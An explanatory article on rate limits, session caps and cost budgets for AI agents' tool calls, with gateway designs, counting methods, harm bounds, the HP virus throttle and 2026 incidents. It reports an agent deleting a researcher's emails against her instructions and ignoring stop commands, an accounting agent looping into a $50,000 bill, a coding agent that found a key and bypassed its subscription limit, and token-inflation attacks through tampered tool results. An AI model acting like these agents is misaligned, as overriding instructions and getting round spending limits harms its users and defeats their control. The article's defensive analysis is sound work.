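# Rate limits on AI agents' tool calls

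## How an agent's tool calls are checked and counted

A rate limit on an AI agent's tool calls caps how many times the agent may use a tool, such as a function that sends an email or queries a database, within a set period. Web services have long limited their customers' requests in this way to protect servers from overload, and network engineers use the same counting methods to control data traffic. A rate limit can also restrain an AI agent that does damage through many actions, each of which its operator permits.

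*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool-using agent as a language model that can call functions and chooses which to call, with what arguments and in what order. The model only produces text. A tool call is structured text requesting that other software run a named function with given inputs, and it has no effect on the outside world until that software acts on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts both looking up a file and deleting one as tool invocations. It cites a study of public repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of them built to take actions.

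### From request to execution

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, gives these requests a common form. A server provides the tools, and a client in the agent's software connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tools, defines each tool with a name and a schema for its arguments. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the server a request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the function and returns the result to the client, which passes it to the model to determine the next step.

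A user might ask a mail agent to clear out old newsletters. The agent can search the mailbox, read messages and delete them. To delete a message, the model produces a request that names the delete function and gives the message's identifier. The client passes the request to the mail server, which deletes the message and returns a confirmation. Then the model produces the next request. If the tool deletes one message at a time, deleting three hundred newsletters takes three hundred calls.

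A gateway is a component outside the model that receives each tool call and decides whether it runs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents that manage computing clusters, places a gateway between the agents and all tool servers. For each call, the gateway sends a structured query to a policy engine, a separate program that evaluates rules. The query lists the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and some facts about the session.

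Microsoft has published a similar component as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, a collection of software for controlling agents. In the draft specification, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), the gateway receives the agent's identifier, the tool's name and the parameters before anything reaches the server, and it returns a yes or no with a reason. If the answer is yes, the call goes ahead, and the gateway scans the server's response for leaked credentials and planted instructions. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, requires the limit check to run before any tool logic, so that a refused request has no side effects.

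Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the checkpoint, from a guard right beside the model to a check inside the service that owns the data. A checkpoint nearer the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce its decisions than one nearer the resource. A guard beside the model fails altogether if the agent can reach a tool by some other route. A counter likewise registers only the calls that pass through it.

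### What a content rule takes into account

Most rules a gateway applies are content rules, which allow or deny a call based on its tool name and arguments, without regard to earlier calls. The simplest check only the name. For example, a sample rule in Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, the rate-limiting lesson of the toolkit's tutorial, denies any call to a tool named `delete_database`. Kekatos and colleagues list other typical rules: refusing a payment above some amount, restricting the agent to a list of tools chosen for the task, and asking the user before any deletion.

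A tool call's arguments often matter more than the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a command that sets how many copies of an application run. Most values are routine, but setting the number to zero shuts the application down. A rule on the argument can separate these two cases, which a list of permitted tool names cannot do.

A sensible content rule for the mail agent might permit deletion in the newsletter folder and refuse it everywhere else, but it can't limit how many newsletters the agent deletes. The rule checks only the tool's name and arguments, so it always gives the same verdict on the same kind of call. If it permits deleting one newsletter, it also permits deleting the three-hundredth, because the number of earlier deletions isn't one of its inputs. Making the rule stricter doesn't help, because the operator can still only forbid a kind of deletion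 entirely or permit it without limit.

Policy engines can use information beyond the call itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that may search the web freely but may send email only if the task's record contains an approval for communication. This rule depends on a fact about the task, but not on how many emails the agent has sent. Kekatos and colleagues also note that some rule engines keep state between calls, and that with enough custom code their rules can check a limited stretch of history. A rule that does this is no longer strictly a content rule.

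A counter is about the smallest record of past calls a gateway can keep. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, includes a direct test of one. The test capped a tool that runs system commands at 30 calls in 60 seconds. Of 35 consecutive calls, the first 30 ran and the last five were refused. The log recorded the rate limit as the reason for all five refusals, with no content rule involved. The test shows that the counter counts correctly, but it does not measure whether the limit prevents harm.

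### Three ways of counting

"Thirty calls in 60 seconds" sounds unambiguous, but it has at least three readings, and they permit different numbers of calls.

The fixed window is the oldest way to interpret a rate limit and uses the fewest computing resources. The gateway divides time into blocks of equal length, such as one minute, and keeps a single count, which returns to zero at the start of each block. When a call arrives and the count is below the limit N, the gateway adds one and lets the call through; otherwise it refuses the call. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent, uses a fixed-window counter for each tool and counts only the calls it allows.

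The problem occurs at the boundary between two blocks. The documentation of PyCurb, a software package with several such counters, gives an example with a limit of 100 requests a minute. A client sends 100 requests at 59.999 seconds, which count toward the first block, and another 100 at 60.001 seconds, which count toward the second. The server accepts 200 requests in about two milliseconds, though neither block exceeds the limit. Twice the limit is the most that the server can accept in any period the length of a block, because such a period overlaps at most two blocks and each accepts no more than the limit.

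A sliding window avoids dividing time into blocks. Under Microsoft's gateway specification, the gateway keeps a list of the times of each agent's recent calls. When a new call arrives, the gateway deletes every time older than the window (300 seconds by default) and counts the rest. If fewer than the maximum remain (100 by default), it adds the current time to the list and allows the call. Otherwise, it refuses the call. Scrimba's *Sliding window algorithms*, a lesson from a coding school, describes the same procedure as a window that ends at the request being decided, so a burst of calls cannot straddle a boundary between blocks.

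This method guarantees that the gateway allows at most N calls in any window, wherever the window starts. When the gateway allowed the last call in a window, its list held fewer than N calls, including every other call allowed in that window. The last call therefore brought the window's total to at most N.

This takes memory, since the gateway has to store up to N timestamps for every counter. Many systems therefore use an approximation that uses less memory. It keeps only the totals for the current and previous blocks and assumes that calls in the previous block arrived evenly, an assumption that Upstash, a database provider, cautions about in its documentation. When calls arrive unevenly, the system can admit more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 calls a minute and 100 calls arrive in the last second of one minute. Halfway through the next minute, the approximation counts those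 100 calls as 50 and admits 50 more, which brings the true total for the preceding 60 seconds to 150.

A sliding window limits the size of a burst but does not spread the calls out. Under a limit of 100 calls in 300 seconds, an agent can make all 100 in the first second and then none for almost five minutes. Microsoft's specification therefore overstates the benefit when it recommends the sliding window over the token bucket for smoother enforcement "without burst spikes".

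The token bucket handles bursts more directly, by setting separate limits for burst size and steady rate. Its tokens are permits, not the units of text that language models process. The bucket has a capacity of b permits and gains new ones at a rate r until it is full. Each call takes one permit. If the bucket is empty, the gateway refuses the call and leaves the bucket unchanged. In practice, the gateway stores only the number of permits left and the time of the last update, and calculates the refill when the next call arrives.

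Microsoft's tutorial gives the example of a bucket that holds three permits and gains one a second. Five requests arrive at once. The first three go through and empty the bucket. The limiter refuses the fourth and fifth and returns a wait time of one second, after which one more request can pass.

The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. At the start of any interval of length T the bucket holds at most b permits. During the interval it gains at most rT more. Every call that goes through uses up one, so the number of calls in the interval cannot exceed

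b + rT.

Suppose the mail agent's operator gives its delete function a bucket of 10 permits, refilled at one every six seconds, or 10 a minute. If the agent attempts a hundred deletions at once, ten succeed and the rest fail. If it instead attempts one deletion every second, starting from a full bucket, the first eleven succeed because one new permit arrives while the agent is using up the original ten. The twelfth, 11 seconds after the first, fails. The thirteenth succeeds, and from then on only one attempt in six does. By 60 seconds the agent has deleted 20 messages, which is what the formula gives for T = 1 minute. An agent that deletes one message every six seconds or slower never reaches the limit.

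So a token bucket set to "10 a minute" can allow more than 10 calls in a single minute. The table compares the three methods by applying the guarantees above to the mail agent's numbers.

| Method | What the gateway stores | Most deletions within a few milliseconds | Most in any minute | Most in any hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 10 a minute | one count and the current block | 20 | 20 | 610 |
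| Exact sliding window, 10 a minute | up to 10 times | 10 | 10 | 600 |
| Token bucket, capacity 10, refill 10 a minute | permits left and one time | 10 | 20 | 610 |

The choice matters little over an hour but a good deal over a few milliseconds, because the fixed window can allow a second ten deletions immediately after the first ten, while the bucket needs a full minute to supply them. With the bucket, an operator can also lower the burst and keep the same long-run rate by changing only the capacity. With a capacity of 2 and the same refill rate, the mail agent could still delete about 600 messages an hour, but never more than two at once. To get the same result from a sliding window, the operator has to reduce both the limit and the window, to 2 calls in 12 seconds.

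### Caps on a whole session

Under all three methods, an agent that has reached the limit can wait and then continue. Over an eight-hour day, the mail agent's bucket would allow as many as 4,810 deletions. A session cap instead limits the total number of calls in one task or session, and waiting does not restore any calls.

Microsoft's toolkit offers both a session cap and a token bucket. The session cap is a line in the policy file, `max_tool_calls: 3`. In the tutorial's example, the first three calls run, the toolkit refuses the next two, and the agent stops. The tutorial recommends a session cap for an agent whose task should need only a known number of calls, and a token bucket for protecting a service that can take only so many requests a second. Production systems often use both, it says, with the session cap as a safety net. For a session of length T with a total cap of M, the two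 limits together allow at most the smaller of M and b + rT calls. If the mail agent had a session cap of 100 deletions on top of its bucket, it could reach the cap after nine minutes at the earliest, and could then delete nothing more that session.

According to the tutorial, the toolkit's rule evaluator does not enforce `max_tool_calls`. The setting limits calls only if the developer's own program reads it from the file, counts the calls and stops the agent.

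The toolkit's version for Strands, a library for building agents, counts calls automatically. In an example from Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a rule allows the `send_email` tool only if the session's call count is below five, and the software keeps a separate count for each tool. The cap is written as an ordinary rule about one call, with the count supplied by the gateway as an input. A short policy in Microsoft's introduction to the toolkit likewise lists a limit of 100 calls a minute alongside a ban on write operations and a requirement for human approval. A separate design question is whether the gateway should count a call before or after it applies the other rules.

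### Whose calls the counter counts

The guarantees above mean little until the operator decides which calls share a counter. The gateway stores each count under a key, a combination of labels such as agent, tool, user or session. The MCP specification requires every server to limit the rate of tool invocations but doesn't specify the key, and published designs use different ones.

The sliding-window limiter in Microsoft's gateway keeps one count per agent across all tools. With the default limit of 100 calls, a mail agent that has just read 95 messages can delete only five, while one that has read nothing can delete 100. A separate counter for each tool avoids this and lets the operator set a lower limit for deleting than for reading. *aiAuthZ* counts each tool separately, but all the agents in a workspace share the same counters. *OpenPort Protocol* requires the key, which determines which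 calls are counted together, to combine at least the agent's credential and the network address it calls from, chiefly to prevent someone with a stolen credential from copying out data quickly. It also recommends finer keys, such as the application, so that several credentials for the same application can share one limit.

If the key is too broad, one user's legitimate calls use up another's permits. If it is too narrow, an agent that can spread its calls over k separate counters gets k times the allowance, or k(b + rT) calls in a token bucket. antirez's *Rate Limiting Patterns* warns that this can happen by accident when a service runs on several servers with separate local counts, because each server allows the full limit. Keeping all the counts in a single shared store fixes this. Microsoft's specification requires the gateway to strip spaces from agent identifiers and convert them to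 lowercase, since otherwise "Mail-Agent" and "mail-agent" would each have their own allowance.

Sessions are the least reliable key to count by. In Microsoft's gateway, an agent may by default hold ten sessions at once, each with its own label for rate limiting, and opening an eleventh closes the oldest. A limit on each session does little to restrain an agent that can open sessions at will. MCP itself no longer has sessions. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July release, each request is now independent and names its client. The change helps with counting by tool, because the tool's name is now in a header that a gateway can read without unpacking the message. To count by session, the gateway has to issue and track its own sessions. A name that the client writes into its own request is a weak basis for a counter unless something verifies it, which is why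 *aiAuthZ* establishes the user's identity from cryptographically signed messages before it applies any policy.

A reasonable key for the mail agent combines the agent, the delete function and the user who owns the mailbox, so the ten permits cover one agent's deletions in one person's mail. Reading, searching and deletions in a colleague's mailbox take no permits from this bucket, and starting a new session does not refill it.

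## The case for limiting the number of calls

An agent can make several tool calls a second, while a person needs minutes to notice that something is wrong, find out what it is and stop the agent. Much of the damage happens in those minutes. A call cap slows the agent down, so it does less damage before someone stops it.

A cap also works when the operator doesn't know what has gone wrong. To write a content rule, an operator has to foresee which calls will be harmful, and an agent can go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. It may have lost track of its instructions, or a failing tool may have trapped it in a loop of retries. Sometimes the cause is an attack. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes attackers who use prompts to trap an agent in a loop and run up its owner's bills. These problems need different fixes, but they all appear at the gateway as too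 many calls, so a single counter can limit them.

An operator who relies on a cap accepts that some harmful calls will go through. In return, the operator can calculate beforehand how many.

### How much harm a cap lets through

Let h be the most harm that any one call can do, in whatever unit suits the case, such as messages lost or dollars spent. Let t be the time from the agent's first harmful call until someone stops it. If n calls go through in that time, the total harm is at most hn, because each call adds no more than h. A token bucket with capacity b and refill rate r keeps n to at most b + rt, so the total harm is at most

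h(b + rt).

The mail agent's bucket holds 10 permits and gains 10 a minute. Each call deletes one message, so h is one message. Suppose the agent starts deleting the wrong messages at five a second and its owner stops it after five minutes. It would delete 5 × 300 = 1,500 messages without the cap, but at most 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 with it.

The formula also shows that with each further minute of delay in responding, the owner loses 300 more messages without the cap and 10 more with it, so after an hour the totals are 18,000 and 610. The cap makes no difference if the response comes within the first two seconds, because the agent can make ten calls in that time using the permits that were in the bucket at the start. For longer delays, the refill rate matters far more than the capacity. Halving the capacity would save the owner five messages over the five minutes, while halving the refill rate would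 save 25.

The operator chooses b and r in the formula but has to estimate t. Dehghantanha's list of proposed measures of an agent's security includes "time-to-contain", which is close to t. An operator could measure it in a drill by setting off a harmless runaway and timing the staff's response.

The bound holds only under certain assumptions, and it is useful only if h is small. A limit of 60 calls gives little protection if one call can empty a mailbox. The operator can keep h small by restricting what the tool can do, for example with a delete function that accepts a single message identifier but no lists or search terms. h also has to cover the worst circumstances in which the agent might make the call. Deleting a copy of a contract does no harm while another copy exists, but deleting the last one loses the contract.

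The counter must also register every call that can do the same harm, including any system command the mail agent could use to delete messages. If an agent has several harmful tools, each with its own cap, the total bound is the sum of the individual bounds. If even one of those tools is uncapped, the total has no bound. For example, an operator who caps deletion but not forwarding knows how many messages the agent can delete in five minutes, but not how many it can send to a stranger.

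Finally, someone has to notice the harm and step in. If nobody does, t keeps growing and the rate limit only spreads the damage over a longer period. A session cap of M calls doesn't depend on a person, because the harm in one session can't exceed hM however long the agent runs. A rate limit can also shorten t, because an agent that keeps hitting its limit is behaving oddly, and the gateway can raise an alarm or stop the agent on that evidence alone. Researchers at Hewlett-Packard built and tested a limiter of this kind more than twenty years ago.

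### The virus throttle

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) starts from the observation that viruses and worms spread far faster than people can respond, which greatly increases the damage. Twycross and Williamson's *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003) gives the example of SQLSlammer, a worm that infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes.

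Antivirus programs of the time mostly compared incoming files with signatures, which are fragments of the code of known viruses. Skilled people had to write a signature for each new virus while it kept spreading. Williamson proposed limiting what left an infected machine instead. An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy one makes connections more slowly, and many of them go to machines it contacted recently. Twycross and Williamson argue that programmers can write a virus in an enormous number of ways, each needing its own signature, but that a virus can spread quickly in far fewer ways. Limits on the number of an agent's tool calls have the same advantage over rules about what the calls may contain.

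The throttle is a program that intercepts the first packet of every outgoing connection and looks up the destination in a list of up to five recent contacts. If the destination is on the list, the throttle sends the packet at once. If it isn't but the list has room, the throttle adds it and sends the packet at once. Otherwise, the packet goes into a delay queue.

Once a second, the throttle sends the packet at the front of the queue, along with any others for the same destination. It adds that destination to the list and removes the oldest entry. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle removes the oldest entry, which leaves room for one new contact. A machine can therefore connect to its five latest contacts without limit, but in the long run it can reach only one new machine a second. For new contacts, this is close to a token bucket that holds one permit and gains one a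 second, except that the throttle starts with five free places.

The throttle delays connections instead of refusing them, so that mistakes do little harm. A user whose legitimate connection is queued waits a moment, often without noticing.

The queue also serves as an alarm. When Twycross and Williamson observed ordinary users, the queue rarely held more than a handful of packets. A worm that tries 20 new machines a second adds 20 packets in the time that the throttle releases one. They therefore set a limit of 100 packets, at which the throttle blocks all further connection attempts from the machine. If a worm makes a attempts a second and the throttle releases r, a queue with room for Q packets fills in about

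Q/(a − r)

seconds. The faster the worm, the sooner the throttle cuts it off.

To measure these times, Twycross and Williamson set up an isolated network with a gateway and one machine running Windows 2000. They infected the machine with Nimda, a real worm, and then with a test worm whose speed they could set. The test worm could start only on machines where they had already installed its software, so it could not escape. For SQLSlammer they used a second version of the throttle, because that worm sends single packets without first setting up a connection. The table gives their average results.

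| Worm | Connection attempts per second | Time until the throttle stopped it | Connections allowed before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 80 | 1.04 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 150 | 0.21 s | 0 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 |
| SQLSlammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

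At 20 attempts a second, the test worm would have made about 109 connection attempts in the 5.44 seconds before the throttle stopped it, and five got through. The throttle then blocked all new connections from the machine, without anyone having to identify the worm.

The paper isn't entirely consistent about these figures. Its text gives Nimda's speed as around 200 attempts a second, not 120, and says that the throttle takes less than five seconds to stop a worm making 20 attempts a second. The fastest stopping times are also hard to reconcile with the stated speeds. For the test worm at 20 and 100 attempts a second, the formula predicts 5.3 and 1.0 seconds, close to the measurements. At 200 it predicts 0.5 seconds, but the table lists 0.02. At a steady 200 attempts a second, a worm would make only four attempts in 0.02 seconds, far too few to fill a queue of 100. Presumably the fast worms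 made their first attempts in a burst well above their average speed. The results for the slower worms are a better guide to how the throttle behaves.

The experiments stopped at 20 attempts a second, and slower worms are harder for this design to catch. A worm that tries two new machines a second would take about 100 seconds to fill the queue, and would reach about 100 machines in that time. A worm that tries only one a second would never fill it. The alarm therefore works best against the fastest worms and allows the most harm from those just above the permitted rate.

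In a second experiment, Twycross and Williamson measured how far Nimda spread among 16 vulnerable machines. They infected one machine, varied how many of the 16 had the throttle, and ran each setup ten times. Without throttles, Nimda reached all 16 machines in just over 20 minutes on average. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines didn't slow the worm, and the average time even fell slightly. With throttles on three quarters of them, the worm reached only about half the machines in the same time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, the worm didn't spread at all.

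The worm's network traffic fell more evenly. It dropped by about a quarter with throttles on a quarter of the machines, by more than half with throttles on half, and to about a tenth of its original level with throttles on three quarters. A throttle slows only the machine it runs on, so an unprotected machine can keep infecting the others at full speed. Agents don't usually copy themselves, but an operator who caps calls through one route to a tool and not through another has a similar problem.

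A limiter is useless if people switch it off because it gets in their way. Twycross and Williamson installed the throttle on several researchers' machines and received no complaints about the network. They then started a larger trial on a shared gateway, where early results showed no noticeable slowdown. They also recorded traffic from HP's internal network and ran it through a simulated throttle. Most of it passed without delay, and the simulator flagged none of the legitimate traffic as a worm's. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on stopping times, because they describe much of it as preliminary and don't report how many connections the throttle delayed or for how long.

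Williamson adapted the idea to email in 2003. A virus that travels by email sends messages at a much higher rate than a person does, and to different addresses. Williamson analysed normal emailing behaviour, designed a limiter to fit it and tested an implementation with real viruses. He reports that it quickly slowed and stopped the viral messages without affecting normal ones. Nazario (2004) released *vthrottle-0.53.tar.gz*, a version for mail servers that let an administrator limit how much email each user and machine could send and exempt chosen senders. For instant messaging, *virus throttling instant messaging* concludes from an analysis of users' contact lists that throttling would greatly reduce the effects of malicious programs and be fairly easy to add at the messaging server.

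The queue alarm has to be changed for AI agents because many of them wait for the result of one call before making the next, so a delay queue would hold a single call and never fill up. A gateway can instead refuse the excess calls and count the refusals. Suppose the mail agent attempts five deletions a second and the gateway blocks all its calls after 100 refusals. That would take about 22 seconds, and 13 deletions would have gone through by then, compared with up to 60 for the owner who took five minutes to respond.

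That calculation assumes that the agent keeps trying at the same speed. If it slows down after a refusal, the alarm comes later or not at all, though the bucket still limits the deletions.

The throttle's good record with normal traffic is harder to transfer to agents. Healthy machines seldom contacted more than one new machine a second, while the worms in the tests attempted at least 20, so a limit could easily be set between the two rates. An agent clearing out newsletters may correctly delete five messages a second, but it would delete the wrong messages at the same speed, so a limit that stopped the wrong deletions would also hold up the correct ones.

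### Two runaway agents

In two incidents in 2026, an agent acted faster than people could stop it, as the argument describes. Neither incident tested a call cap, so any figure for what a cap would have saved is an estimate.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told it not to act without her approval. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but this time the agent began removing messages anyway. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. She had to run to the Mac mini the agent was using and shut down its processes.

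According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. The agent wrote afterwards that it remembered the rule and had broken it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a database entry with a machine-written summary, likewise describes the agent as ignoring her commands. A language model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is poor evidence of the cause, and Yue's explanation is more plausible. A gateway that counted deletions could have applied its limit whether the agent had lost the instruction or ignored it.

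The incident also shows why t can be long even when the owner is watching. Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, but her messages had no effect because they went to the same agent that had already dropped her first instruction. She had to go to another machine to stop it. A cap in a separate gateway would have slowed the deletions while she got there.

How much harm a call limit would have prevented depends on what each call did. The agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages, but that may not have taken hundreds of calls. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post with a description of her screenshots, in which the agent runs commands in a terminal. One command searches the inbox for up to 20 messages. Another, labelled "Nuclear option", is meant to trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on a list of messages to keep. A limit on terminal calls would count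 that as one call, or a few, and would probably allow it. The harm bound would have been useful here only if Yue's agent had a delete function that took one message at a time and no terminal with which to bypass it.

The other incident comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultancy that describes how companies moved during the year from AI tools that gave advice to agents that carry out operations. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) recounts the case study, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop without any attacker being involved. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions in progress.

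Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details that he attributes to Mandiant's report. A financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, and when the tool it called to format the record failed, it repeatedly tried to correct the record. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that a spending alert would have come too late and that the operator needed a limit that the gateway checks before each call. In his hypothetical example, the agent reaches its rate cap at call 200 and stops.

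The published figures allow a rough estimate of the charges under a rate limit. Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is a little over four a second, close to the speed of the runaway mail agent, and the average charge was about $3.33 a call. A bucket with 10 permits and a refill of 10 a minute would have let through at most 610 calls in the hour, for about $2,000. The estimate holds only if the expensive calls passed through the counter. If most of the charges came from the agent's requests to its own language model, a gateway between the agent and its tools would have missed them. The estimate also excludes the disrupted transactions, since a single wrong change to a billing database can do damage unrelated to the price of the call.

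A case of stolen access to AI models shows how such a bill grows when it takes longer for anyone to step in. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports that someone with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. That is at least 17 calls a second, at about $2 each. These were a thief's requests to models, not an agent's tool calls, but a cap limits the cost of both in the same way. The same bucket would have allowed 4,810 calls in eight hours, costing just under $10,000 at the average price. However, a thief who ran into the limit could have made each call more expensive, for example by asking for much longer answers, and the average price would then have been too low a value for h.

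## The case for limiting cost and consequences instead

A call cap counts every call equally, although calls differ enormously in what they cost and what they change. Suppose the mail agent's delete function accepted a list of up to 100 messages. The bucket would still allow at most 60 calls in the five minutes before the owner steps in, but those calls could delete 6,000 messages, because h in the harm bound would rise from one message to 100.

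A budget limits the number of messages the agent can delete. With a budget of 60, the agent can delete 60 messages one at a time or all in a single call, and the next deletion fails either way. If it tries to delete 100 at once, the gateway refuses the call because that exceeds the remaining budget.

A call cap can even make each mistake larger, because an agent that keeps reaching the cap can get more done by putting more messages into each call. A message budget removes this incentive.

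A delete function limited to one message per call avoids the problem, but an operator can't restrict every tool this way. A single terminal command or database query can change any number of records, which is often why the agent has the tool.

### Weights and budgets

To enforce a budget, the gateway gives each call a weight w and refuses any call that would push the total above a limit B:

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≤ B.

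A session cap is the special case in which every weight is 1. Weights also work with a token bucket. A call of weight w takes w permits instead of one, so the total weight over a time t is at most b + rt. The capacity b must be at least as large as the heaviest legitimate call, since a call that needs 100 permits can never run if the bucket holds only 10. But raising the capacity to 100 also allows a burst of 100 calls of weight 1.

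*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that help run networks and computer systems, sets separate budgets for weighted tool calls, model tokens, time and the risk of a harmful change. Because the budgets are separate, the operator doesn't have to put a dollar value on a deleted record.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores the consequences of a tool call by multiplying two numbers. One is a fixed severity for the tool, based on facts such as whether it can change data and how sensitive the data is. The other grows with the size of the call, measured by the records affected, the amount of money or the cost of undoing it. *CASEL* caps the product at 1, so above a certain size a larger call scores no higher. Two very large deletions would therefore use up the same amount of a budget built on these scores, even if one were much larger than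 the other.

Each kind of limit needs some information before the call runs.

| What the budget limits | What the gateway needs beforehand | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | length of the request and a maximum length for the answer | the provider doesn't enforce the maximum |
| Charges for services | price of the call | the price depends on the result, or the bill comes late |
| Payments to others | the amount in the arguments | another tool can also send money |
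| Records changed | number of records the call will affect | the call gives a search term, not a list |
| Recipients | the addresses, including members of mailing lists | one address delivers to thousands of people |

If the agent asks to delete everything older than a certain date, the gateway can first run only the search and count the results. It should then pass on the identifiers of the messages it counted instead of the search term, in case new messages match in the meantime. A recipient budget can count only addresses that are new to the agent, as the virus throttle counted only new machines, so that a long exchange with one colleague doesn't use it up.

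An agent that hands work to helpers should have to share its budget with them. If each helper started with a full budget, the agent could multiply its own by creating more helpers. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, a helper's budget comes out of its parent's, so they can't both spend it. The framework tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars, and stops a run when any limit is used up. It doesn't include model prices, however, so the developer's application has to deduct the dollars spent. An earlier version let a parent increase its own budget by giving a helper a negative one, and ignored dollar budgets that had run out.

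Some limits sold as spending caps don't stop spending. *API Cost Protection*, a guide by Zuplo, which sells gateways, distinguishes hard caps, which block further requests, from soft caps, which let them through and bill the customer later. Even a cap meant to be hard can fail if the charges arrive late. In *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, an unconfirmed account on a Google forum, a user describes owing 138 euros despite a cap of 8 euros, apparently because the service billed the usage four days late.

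A budget, like a call cap, limits only the usage it counts. Another unconfirmed post, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes a coding agent that reached its user's subscription limit, then found a key in a file and wrote scripts that called the paid service directly, costing about $453 in one day. The user's bill for the month was $812.47, although the organisation's spending limit was $600.

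### Reserving tokens before the model uses them

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a design that avoids late charges by setting tokens aside before each model call. It defends against attackers who try to run up an agent's bill by tampering with what its tools return. For example, an attacker might insert a very long text into a search result. A model normally processes the whole conversation again at every step, so the owner pays for that text many times, even if the agent makes no extra tool calls.

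A trusted program outside the agent, called the host, first divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but can't add subtasks. The host checks records, such as whether an order has changed, to decide whether a subtask is finished, rather than relying on the agent's report. Once the subtask is finished, the host unlocks the next one and replaces the old conversation with a short summary made by fixed rules, so inserted text doesn't carry over.

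Each subtask gets one token budget. To set it, Chen and colleagues recorded ordinary runs and took the most demanding subtask in each training task. They found the level that 95% of these subtasks did not exceed, corrected it using tasks left out of the estimate, and added a margin of 2%. If a subtask's first request is larger than this estimate, the host sets the budget to the size of that request. Retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't give it a second budget.

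Before every model call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the whole request plus the longest permitted answer. Suppose a subtask has 50,000 tokens left, the request is 12,000 tokens and the answer may be up to 16,000. The gateway reserves 28,000. If the answer is only 1,000 tokens, the gateway deducts 13,000 and releases the other 15,000, leaving the subtask with 37,000. As long as the provider enforces the maximum answer length, no call can use more tokens than were reserved for it, and the run can't exceed its overall limit. However, the gateway will refuse a call that might not fit, even if it probably would.

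If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host can try to recover it with tokens from a separate pool. All subtasks share this pool, which holds 10% of the run's overall limit, and the host allows at most three recovery attempts per run. The pool is never refilled, even after a successful recovery. Otherwise an attacker could cause failures on purpose to get the agent fresh tokens.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) explains why such a limit has to cover the whole run. In the system it describes, a failed step can send an earlier step back to be redone, and each then gets its full number of attempts again. If every step had its own allowance for such repairs, two steps could send work back to each other forever. With one allowance of R repairs for the whole run, the total number of attempts is at most R + 1 times the number allowed without repairs. For example,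 a run of five steps, with three attempts allowed per step and two repairs allowed in total, makes at most 45 attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested their design on τ²-bench, where agents use tools to help simulated customers of businesses such as airlines and shops. They used two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 354 tasks for training, 88 for choosing settings and 127 for the final test. The main baseline was an agent with the same subtasks, tools, and step and time limits, but without the verified progress, token budgets, gateway controls or recovery pool.

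The controls did little harm to performance on honest tasks. With Qwen, the controlled and baseline agents both completed 76% of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens each on average. With DeepSeek, the controlled agent completed 86%, against 83% for the baseline, and used 1.4% fewer tokens. Results for individual businesses varied more, but some of the groups were small. For example, a 10-point gain on airline tasks with Qwen was a difference of two tasks out of 20.

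Chen and colleagues then tried three attacks at four strengths each. One added 128 KiB of text to the conversation after a tool call, up to four times per task. Another padded a single tool result with up to 512 KiB of repeated text. The third replaced up to four tool calls with fake timeout errors and told the agent to retry. The table gives the results for Qwen at the highest strength.

| Attack | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, with controls | Change in tasks completed |
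|---|---|---|---|
| Added text, four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four fake errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

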